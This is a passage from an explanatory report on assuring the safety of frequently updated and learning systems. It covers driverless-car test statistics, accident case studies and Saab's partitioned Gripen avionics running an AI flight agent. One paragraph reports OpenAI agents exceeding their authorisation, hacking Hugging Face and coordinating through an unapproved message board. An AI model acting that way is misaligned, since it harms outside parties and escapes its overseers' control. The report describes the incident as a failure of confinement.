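Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how much a test should change an assessor's mind. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls their example of commercial aviation. Test flights before certification added almost nothing to confidence in a rate of 10^-9 per hour. Regulators still certified aircraft that went on to have excellent safety records, because they also relied on evidence from design and verification, which learned components weaken.

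*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

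In the mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether a company could show that its cars were safe enough for mass use before anyone allowed it. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is mass use, so its record comes too late for that decision. The record can still show whether the decision was right, as the crash records of today's driverless fleets may do.

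Other objections make the task harder. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, deaths outnumber fatal crashes by about 9%, so this change would raise the distance to roughly 300 million miles. The public may also want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenfold reduction in German road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. A target 100 times better than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles. Phil Koopman (2025), who writes on the safety of autonomous vehicles, added in the same discussion that an overall rate is only part of safety, because it can hide negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group to another.

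### What does a weekly release do to the evidence?

The formula assumes that the system and the way people use it do not change during the test. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year. Together they cover 50 million miles a year, so they would need five and a half years to reach RAND's 275 million. If the company replaces the software every week, each version covers about 960,000 miles.

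A week without a crash at that distance is weak evidence that the cars are safe. The formula gives an upper limit of about 312 crashes per 100 million miles, while RAND's figure for reported crashes by human drivers was 190. The company could be 95% confident only that its cars crashed no more than about 1.6 times as often as people do. To drive 275 million miles on each weekly version, it would need about 286,000 cars.

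The strict approach is to count each version separately. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) does this for reliability claims, stating that the testing must use the same version of the software. But earlier driving is still relevant after a change as small as correcting a spelling mistake on the dashboard. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), the safety case for a car that receives updates must include arguments that the present design is safe and that the vehicle will stay safe over future releases. The company and the regulator need some way to decide how much of the old evidence still applies to each version, which is a separate question from whether the law allows its release.

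### Starting with some confidence

Engineers already know something about a car before road tests begin, and *conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for taking that knowledge into account. Bayesian inference starts with a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. In the conservative version, engineers state only a few beliefs they can defend and assume the least favourable case for everything else.

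*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using RAND's figures. Suppose that the engineers are 90% sure, before any driving, that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, there is a 10% chance that the car is only just worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is safer are therefore 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must be 19 to 1, so the evidence from driving has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1.

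Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^((p - g)n), where p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and g is the engineers' goal of one hundredth of that. The car must therefore drive ln(2.1)/(p - g) miles, or about 69 million, which is a quarter of RAND's figure. But if the engineers are only 10% sure at the start, the odds are 1 to 9 and the driving must multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's method requires.

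The method requires the initial confidence to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Confidence in the learned parts alone would be much harder to defend. The advantage also disappears if people die during the test. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required about 79 billion miles, even with 90% initial confidence, while the classical method required 5 billion.

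Assurers can also require less confidence at the start. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), but an aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The paper points out that a regulator initially needs confidence in perhaps the first six months of service, when there are few aircraft, rather than in the type's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

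Bloomfield and Rushby call this *bootstrapping*. They estimate that, given 95% initial confidence that the software has no faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction for a period about ten times as long. Ten thousand hours of testing could therefore justify a first year in which the fleet flies 100,000 hours. Early passengers take more risk than later ones. Each period also has to resemble the one before, and a weekly release breaks that condition unless the company can show that the new software is at least as safe as the old.

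### Carrying evidence over from earlier versions

A company might claim that the new version of its car is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far the new version must drive, depending on how sure the engineers are of that claim. In their example, the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the second version is no worse, all the old miles count and it needs no further driving. If they are 99% sure, it must drive about 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million.

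The last figure is far higher than the 69 million miles the first version needed with no earlier test miles, because the engineers had different beliefs about the two versions. They were 90% sure that the first version met their safety goal. They claim only that the second is probably no worse than the first, and in the least favourable case, their 20% doubt about that leaves a substantial chance that the second version is dangerous. If they have independent reasons to be 90% sure that the second version meets the goal, they should use those and test it like the first.

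Whether data from earlier versions can still be used therefore depends on how sure engineers can be that the change did no harm. If the new version differs only in a music player that cannot affect the driving software, they may reasonably be nearly certain. That confidence is much harder to justify after retraining. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, using data from earlier versions of machine-learning components is likely to be infeasible because engineers cannot explain how the models work.

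Changes in the surroundings may be easier to handle. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with the same software. If the engineers are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence that the car meets the required failure rate from about 84% to 90%, and further winter driving then adds little.

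The paper supports the 90% belief by assuming that 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% of summer ones. It gives no rule for getting from those shares to 90%, and it leaves software changes, the case a company with weekly releases most needs covered, for future work. Much of this research comes from an overlapping group of researchers who illustrate their methods with made-up cases, so it is unclear how often a real company could justify the beliefs the methods require.

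### Surrogate measures and simulation

A company can save time by counting injuries, which are more common than deaths. RAND's figure for reported injuries is 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars do no worse than human drivers on that measure. The fleet of 1,000 cars would cover this distance in just over four weeks, compared with five and a half years for the test based on deaths. Four weeks is still too long for a weekly release.

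Injury counts can support a claim about deaths only if the ratio of injuries to deaths is stable. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for each death. A driverless car might avoid most low-speed collisions but occasionally fail to detect a lorry across a motorway, so injuries could fall while deaths rose. A new version of the system could also change the ratio without anyone noticing.

Takeovers by safety drivers, known as disengagements, are even more common. Zhao and colleagues consider predictions of the trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. If a car learns to drive more smoothly, its safety driver may intervene less often even though the car makes rare, dangerous mistakes at the same rate as before.

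The company also has to record the right details. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, it intervenes twice without need and misses two real dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four dangers. They found that such coarse data could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors tried to use it cautiously. Even with detailed records, if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise, usually by simulation.

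Simulation can also supply far more miles than any fleet. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. A company can run each new version through all its simulated journeys before release, which suits weekly updates much better than road testing does. Simulation can also test rare dangers repeatedly. If a child runs into the road once in a million miles, the simulator can stage that event thousands of times and then adjust the result for how rarely it happens. If the car hits the child in one of every 1,000 attempts, its estimated rate for this kind of collision is one per billion miles.

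That estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the figure of one child per million miles. If children actually run out ten times as often, the true collision rate is ten times higher. If the simulated camera shows the child more clearly than a real one would at dusk, the error could be larger still, and it would affect every simulated mile in the same way. Running the simulator for longer would not reveal either mistake. The estimate also leaves out any danger that nobody has thought to simulate, however often it occurs on the road.

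## What do accidents and outages show about the conflict?

Accidents reveal some of the dangers that nobody thought to simulate. If the conflict between generativity and criticality explains an accident, the failure should involve new functions or behaviour that the makers deliberately left room for, and ordinary safety work should have been unlikely to prevent it. Waymo's trouble with school buses comes closest to meeting this test, which the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes fail. In the other cases, a changeable or unpredictable part usually contributed to the danger, but someone had also left out or switched off a fairly simple safeguard.

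### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position. Boeing developed MCAS, software that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down, to deal with the engines' effect on the aircraft's stability (House Transportation Committee, 2020). Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed and then extended it to low speeds. In 2016 the company let it move the tail more than four times as far, according to the US transport department's inspector general (reported in Insurance Journal, 2020).

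The engineers should have revisited the hazard analysis after a change this large. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within four seconds and have plenty of time to recover, so it kept MCAS in a less critical category. Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) identifies that category as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The software read data from a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

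The US aviation regulator, the FAA, should have provided a second safety check. After the crashes, it set up a panel of specialists from 11 aviation and space agencies. The panel found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, while its own office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then passed them to the Boeing unit as well. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the more powerful MCAS, but the certification engineers did not.

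In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down, and MCAS pushed it down again each time the pilots corrected it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. It also criticised FAA guidance for giving no clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew.

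The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA (2021) review of the redesign lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too far. Congress also strengthened the FAA's enforcement powers.

Generativity does not explain these crashes. MCAS followed written rules, no outsider contributed to it, and its engineers could have worked out what it would do with a bad reading. Poor classification explains why MCAS relied on a single sensor, and weak oversight explains how that design passed certification. There is also some evidence of commercial pressure. The panel found signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, and congressmen DeFazio and Larsen cited the record of a 2013 meeting as evidence that Boeing tried to downplay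 MCAS.

The case is still relevant to generative systems because the FAA approved the changes under a rule that lets a manufacturer reassess only the parts of an aircraft it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. A manufacturer that changes its system every week would accumulate such effects much faster.

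### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the kernel, the part of Windows where a fault can crash the whole computer. Because attackers keep inventing new methods, the company can send customers new detection rules within hours, without releasing a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these rules as configuration data, separate from the product's AI. Each new version of the program goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the rules that exist at the time, so it later runs rules that were not part of its certification.

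In February 2024 the company added a type of rule with 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never read the missing one. Several checks could have caught the mismatch. The tools that build the program did not count the fields, the 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, and the software that vetted new rules was written on the assumption that 21 values would be supplied. The program did not check whether it was reading past the end of its list.

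On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the 21st value, and computers that received it crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than eight million Windows systems were affected. The outage hit airlines, banks and healthcare services, among others. CrowdStrike then added the missing checks, began testing every new rule, and introduced a staged rollout in which a small group of machines receives a rule first. It also gave customers more control over when and where they install new rules.

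The channel was generative in a limited sense, because it let the program run rules that nobody had written when the program was certified. But only CrowdStrike's own engineers wrote those rules. The fault did not depend on a rare combination of settings, and a single test with a non-wildcard value in the 21st field would have found it. The crash happened because tests were missing, and it was so widespread because CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages. CrowdStrike kept the fast channel after adding the new controls, so it could evidently have had both from the start.

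The company may also have misjudged how critical its detection rules were when it decided how to test them. A detection rule seems like minor data, but it could stop any computer that ran the software, including those in hospitals. A supplier of general-purpose software may not know which of its customers' machines are critical, which is a good reason to let customers decide when to accept a change.

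### Uber in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing on public roads, with a safety operator at the wheel, to develop software that could handle any situation that arose there. The NTSB published its report in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer predict her path properly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

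Three other controls might have saved the pedestrian. The software could have braked as soon as it detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second because the company feared false alarms. The Volvo's own emergency braking could have activated, but Uber had disabled it whenever the test software was driving. The operator could have braked, but she was looking at her phone, and Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

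The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's insufficient oversight, among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking switched on and went back to two operators.

The conflict is a good explanation for why Uber weakened the car's emergency response. Uber wanted software that could interpret scenes nobody had described to it in advance, but such software raises false alarms, and a car that brakes hard at every false alarm endangers the traffic behind it. This dilemma did not force Uber to disable a separate braking system or leave one person to watch the road alone. Weak safety management is a better explanation for those decisions.

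### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before stopping.

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some crashes and to pull over out of traffic after others. Safety therefore depended on the part of the software that identified the type of crash. It wrongly registered a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

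California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars three weeks later. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this. The company had also failed to make the dragging clear to regulators. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

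Although the sequence of events was extremely unusual, the engineers could have identified the hazard without foreseeing the other driver. They only needed to ask what would happen if someone were under the car when it pulled over, and a hazard analysis is meant to raise such questions. Pulling over was also behaviour that Cruise had specified. The crash therefore has more to do with the difficulty of perceiving an open world, and with an incomplete hazard analysis, than with a car generating its own actions. The withheld information explains much of what happened to the company, but not the dragging.

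### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes how the new method interacted with the design to avoid blocking buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

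Waymo found this problem by monitoring its cars on the road, after testing before release had failed to prevent it. The first known case was on 22 September, soon after the software reached most of the fleet. Engineers traced the cause in October, and by 17 November every affected car had a fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

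Two federal investigations followed, and both were still unresolved in November 2026. NHTSA opened the first in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car driving across the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off. The NTSB opened the second in January 2026. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that at least four had come after the fix. The NTSB expected to need 12 to 14 months, so its conclusions are due in early 2027.

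At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

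On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query", which asks whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

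The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. If, for example, there were 10 in those two months and 12 in the next four, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to three. Even so, a fix that worked fully should have left very few.

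This case fits the conflict best. Waymo wants its cars to judge for themselves when to wait and when to move, and a routine improvement to one part changed that judgement in a situation where the law leaves no discretion. Stopped school buses are an obvious thing to test, but a small test could easily have missed the fault because the cars usually behaved correctly. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they meet 2,000, the 12 citations over seven weeks amount to about one for every 1,200 encounters. The true failure rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. At the cited rate, a test of 100 typical encounters would have had about a 92% chance of missing the fault, while a test of about 3,500 would have had a 95% chance of finding it. Waymo's simulator could easily run that many, though the simulated encounters would have to be realistic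 enough.

The Austin district also proposed a much simpler control, asking Waymo not to operate while school buses were running, but the company refused. Waymo has accepted similar limits in other cases. After its cars drove into standing water, it restricted their operation in bad weather while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after a fault involving construction zones. Waymo might lose more rides by staying off the road on school mornings and afternoons, so commercial pressure could explain the difference. The company also says its cars are already safer around school buses than human drivers, which would be another reason to keep them running.

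### AI agents in 2026

Agents have more behavioural generativity than any of these vehicles because they work out their own route to a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents went beyond what the company had authorised and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes them coordinating through a shared message board that nobody had approved. Nobody specified this behaviour, so generativity was part of the cause, along with the failure of the controls that should have confined the agents. Those controls were not physical safety systems, so the incident doesn't show how often an autonomous vehicle or medical device would injure someone. The inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI systems, was also much shorter than the NTSB's usually are, and its small team spent a total of six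 days at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff.

### What can these cases show about rates?

One accident can prove that a certified system can fail in a particular way. But these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often generative systems fail, or whether they fail more often than fixed ones. The review of the 737 MAX notes that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and it partly credits the FAA's certification process. CrowdStrike had sent out several rules of the same faulty type without trouble before the one that caused the outage.

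Comparisons with human drivers need the same care. Waymo pointed out that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, compared with about two dozen recorded for its own cars. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so the figures can't be compared fairly without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. An accident can also be consistent with better driving. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its car had slowed to under 6 mph and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model, but the collision would count against the car in a list of accidents whether or not the estimate is right.

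Hindsight also makes the conflict look less important than it may be. Once investigators know what failed, they can nearly always name a simple check that would have prevented it. Before the outage, a test of the 21st field was one of a great many that CrowdStrike's engineers could have added. A missing safeguard is therefore weak evidence against the conflict, because engineers have more safeguards to think of, and less time to do so, when a system changes often or behaves unpredictably. To separate the effect of the conflict from that of missing safeguards, researchers would have to compare failures per hour of use in generative and fixed systems that received similar safety work. Accident reports rarely include the hours of use without failures, which are needed to calculate those rates.

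## How did Saab combine changeable software with flight-critical control?

Since the 1960s, Saab has separated the functions that keep its fighters flying safely from the functions it expects to change. It has moved the boundary with each generation. In the Viggen the boundary was between the computer and the manual controls, in the first Gripen between separate computers, and in the Gripen E between programs that can share a computer. In 2025 Saab let a learned component on the changeable side send commands to the flight-critical functions.

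### From the Viggen to the Gripen E

Saab first put a digital computer into the last versions of its Draken fighter, in the early 1960s. The Viggen, which followed later that decade, had a central computer that collected information from around the aircraft and helped with navigation and landing. But the pilot had to be able to fly safely by hand without it. Because no safety-critical function depended on the computer, Saab could keep adding to its software through the 1970s without risking control of the aircraft. A wrong position on a display might still mislead the pilot.

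Saab had to give up that rule once it wanted computers to fly the aircraft. It tested electronic flight control on a demonstrator in the 1980s, and the Gripen then used computers in place of manual flight controls. Saab now kept the flight-critical systems strictly separate from the mission systems, which handle tasks such as finding targets, and allowed only limited connections between the two.

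New functions kept adding connections between systems. The Gripen's screens could combine data from several systems, which was useful to pilots but required the systems to exchange more data. The C/D version of the late 1990s combined control of the aircraft's vehicle systems, which made start-up and fault monitoring easier but connected more functions to each other. Lakemond and Holmberg's 2018 study identifies two principles that Saab kept throughout: sharing information and separating critical functions. These principles are in tension because a connection that carries useful data can also carry a fault.

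By the 2000s, avionics made up a substantial part of the cost of developing a new version. For the Gripen E, Saab adopted *distributed integrated modular avionics*, in which several physical computers work as one and programs of different criticality can share them. Saab moved to this approach gradually, using experiments, a ground rig with real hardware, and flying demonstrators. The first product to use it was a small unmanned system.

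Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen* describes the system as three layers. Hardware is at the bottom, applications are at the top, and between them is an avionics platform of code, automatic tests and tools. Because the platform separates the applications from the hardware, engineers can also run the applications in a ground rig or on a desktop computer.

### How partitions work

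In the older federated architecture, each function has its own fault-tolerant computer, and the computers exchange little except sensor and control data. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, points out that this separation contains faults as a by-product, because a failure in one computer cannot easily spread to another. Engineers who put several functions on one computer lose that protection and have to recreate it with *partitions*, sections of the computer isolated so that a fault in one cannot disturb the software in the others.

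Suppose one computer manages the fuel, draws the pilot's main display and warns of enemy radar. The engineers first give each program its own region of memory. The hardware blocks the radar-warning program from writing outside its region, so that program cannot corrupt the fuel figures.

Next they divide the processor's time. The operating system might repeat a 50-millisecond cycle, with 20 milliseconds for fuel, 15 for the display, 10 for radar warnings and 5 spare. If a bug puts the radar-warning program in an endless loop, the operating system suspends it after 10 milliseconds and starts the next program on schedule. The pilot loses the warnings, which could be fatal in combat, but the fuel pumps keep working.

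Finally, the engineers list every message that one partition may send to another, with its format and how often it may arrive. The radar-warning program may send the display a list of threats, but it has no channel to the fuel program. The display still has to check what it receives. If the list stops updating, the display should show the pilot that the warnings are out of date, because the pilot could otherwise assume that no new threats have appeared.

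ARINC 653, a widely used standard, defines how such operating systems divide memory and time. *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653–Compliant Avionics* (Lukić et al., 2025) describes a method that generates the allocations and schedules from a model of the whole system and then verifies them, which is safer than writing long tables by hand. But Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, quotes a warning that complying with ARINC 653 does not by itself assure robust partitioning. For example, two programs on different cores of one processor may compete for the same route to memory, so that one slows the other even though both stay within their allocations. A fault in the operating system can affect every partition, so engineers have to develop the operating system as strictly as the most critical program it runs.

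### One update under two designs

According to Aviation Week, adding even a minor function to the older kind of design often requires recertification, because it could affect safety-critical functions. Partitions are meant to let engineers focus their testing on the part they changed and how it fits into the rest of the system.

Take a computer with ten programs, one of which warns of enemy radar. The air force wants it to recognise a new type. Assume that a full test of any program takes 40 hours and a test of the whole aircraft takes 60. If the programs share memory and processor time freely, the new code could disturb any of them, so the engineers repeat everything:

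10 × 40 + 60 = 460 hours

With partitions, they retest the changed program, spend 5 hours on each of the three programs that receive its messages, and then test the whole aircraft:

40 + 3 × 5 + 60 = 115 hours

The update now takes a quarter of the testing, but only if the new code fits the old time allocation. If it needs 12 milliseconds instead of 10, the engineers can take two from the spare time, though they must check the timing of whatever runs next. If it needs 16, there isn't enough spare time, so they have to shorten another program's share and retest that program too.

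Both totals include the 60 hours of whole-aircraft testing, which take up a larger share of each update as the other tests shrink. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, explained that authorities certified aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying software separately from its aircraft. Those were the rules 25 years ago, but the 2018 study also assumes that Saab tests how an updated partition integrates with the overall system.

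Saab says that flight-critical code makes up 10% of the Gripen's software, and that it can add features to the other 90% without recertifying the flight-critical code. These percentages come from a marketing page and measure code, not testing. In EDR Magazine's *Flexibility*, Johan Segertoft, who led development of the Gripen E, says the flight-critical code is allowed one error in 1,000 years of continuous running, or about 8.8 million hours, and even that error must not cause a catastrophe.

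There is some evidence that the separation works in practice. EDR Magazine reports that development aircraft fly with prototype mission software running alongside flight-critical software. AIN (2018), an aviation news outlet, credited the segregated design for two later Gripen E test aircraft receiving many new systems, including computers, soon after the first. But the 2018 study does not compare testing times before and after the change, so it is unknown how much time the change saved.

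### Who works on which part

Software developers have a rule of thumb, *Conway's law*, that the structure of a program reflects how its authors communicate. If the radar team and the display team rarely talk, their programs will probably connect poorly. Management researchers have a broader version, the *mirroring hypothesis*, which predicts that people will work together where the parts they build depend on each other.

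A fairly small group of key people could master the whole of the Viggen, so Saab did not need to plan these ties very carefully. By the early 1990s, nobody could do that for the Gripen. Saab reorganised its engineers into many teams, with separate integration teams to bring their work together, and introduced formal processes for modelling and simulation.

Strict mirroring becomes a problem when the necessary knowledge is outside the firm. If Saab's organisation matched the aircraft part for part, it would have no place for a company that knew how to train an air-combat agent but had never built an aircraft. The 2018 study considers *partial mirroring*, in which a core organisation keeps tight control of the platform and the critical parts while others work more freely on the rest. Partitions make this possible because an outsider's mistakes should stay within the outsider's partition.

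Lakemond and colleagues found that models, simulations and data increasingly serve as a shared reference at Saab for people who cannot understand each other's work. They call these *boundary objects*, a term for things that groups with different expertise can each use for their own purposes. For example, the engineers who wrote a flight simulator's aerodynamics know why the aircraft turns as it does, while an outside company can train software on the simulator without knowing why. The danger is that both groups may rely on the same mistake in the simulator.

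Other firms also have trouble coordinating through shared models. Holtmann's *Using boundary objects and methodological island (BOMI) modeling* describes a method for mapping which teams share which documents and models, developed with five large companies that build complex systems. The companies' feedback suggests that such maps help people understand a complicated organisation. The evaluation did not test whether they prevent faults.

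### Criticality control and market control

If an aircraft maker lets outside software read the radar but not request a turn, it may be protecting the aircraft (criticality control) or sales of its own autopilot (market control).

A firm exercising market control can grant a valued partner an exception if the partnership is worth it. Under criticality control, Saab has to show that another company's software cannot disturb the flight controls, however much it values or trusts that company.

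The owner also needs control of the platform's core. ABB, the industrial-automation firm that Sandberg and colleagues studied, partly lost that control to Microsoft. Saab has its own team for the avionics platform software that sits between the applications and the hardware, so it depends less on a supplier's timetable. But ABB later restricted outside developers more than Saab did in its 2025 tests. ABB let them read data from the machinery but not operate it, while Saab let another company's software steer the aircraft.

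Saab has also admitted far fewer outsiders than ABB. The Gripen E's best-documented outside contribution came from one company, which worked closely with Saab's engineers under a government contract. Open generativity involves loosely coordinated contributors, so this case provides little evidence about whether Saab could keep control with hundreds of them.

### Helsing's agent on the Gripen E

In May and June 2025, Saab flew a Gripen E with Centaur, an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the project. Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, using simulated fights against copies of itself. The training covered combat beyond visual range, where pilots manoeuvre and fire missiles at opponents they cannot see.

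Saab (2025) reported three flights, beginning on 28 May. In the third, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distance and speed, and sometimes cut off the data from the command system, to see how well the agent performed.

*Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Centaur's inputs were the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from commanders. During the fights, Centaur chose the manoeuvres and flew the aircraft. The pilot decided when to switch it on, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time, according to Helsing (2025). Centaur told the pilot when to shoot but did not fire weapons itself. *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (TWZ, 2025) reports that the weapons were simulated.

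Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) states that the first two flights used a simulator and that in the third a pilot followed Centaur's commands. But Saab and Helsing, which are better placed to know, both say that the agent was given control of the aircraft. The first two flights may have involved a real aircraft and a simulated opponent, which would explain the confusion.

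Centaur showed some behavioural generativity. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, flew one of the tests. In Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025), he describes Centaur pretending to take a missile shot before attacking again, as a human pilot might. He also found it predictable, and said it used everything the aircraft could do without exceeding its limits. Wandt is an experienced test pilot, so his testimony is useful, but he works for the company selling the aircraft. Even if none of the three flights had a dangerous failure, they would rule out only failure rates above about 63% per flight, with 95% confidence.

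The architecture mainly saved time. Saab began integration in April and flew the aircraft about eight weeks later, although the whole project took nearly six months. Donald (2025), in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials*, explains that Saab could insert the agent without affecting flight-critical software, and so avoided slow, expensive clearance tests.

An AI agent can fly a fighter without this architecture. In 2023 the US Air Force let AI fly the X-62A, an experimental jet converted from an F-16, in a dogfight against a crewed F-16, with a pilot aboard as a failsafe. Saab instead put Centaur into the Gripen E's ordinary avionics. Segertoft told reporters that this Gripen E was "not a test aircraft", but Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* calls it a testbed, and AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter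 Agent Development* (2026) calls it a trials aircraft. Both descriptions can be right if Saab loaded its standard software onto an aircraft it keeps for trials. The flights would then show that the agent works with the production design, but not that an ordinary squadron could safely use it.

### What the partitions could not do

Saab could not completely separate Centaur from the flight controls, because the agent had to steer the aircraft. Segertoft said that Centaur communicated with the flight control systems and the sensors. Most likely, Centaur requested a manoeuvre and the flight control computers moved the control surfaces, much as they do when a pilot moves the stick.

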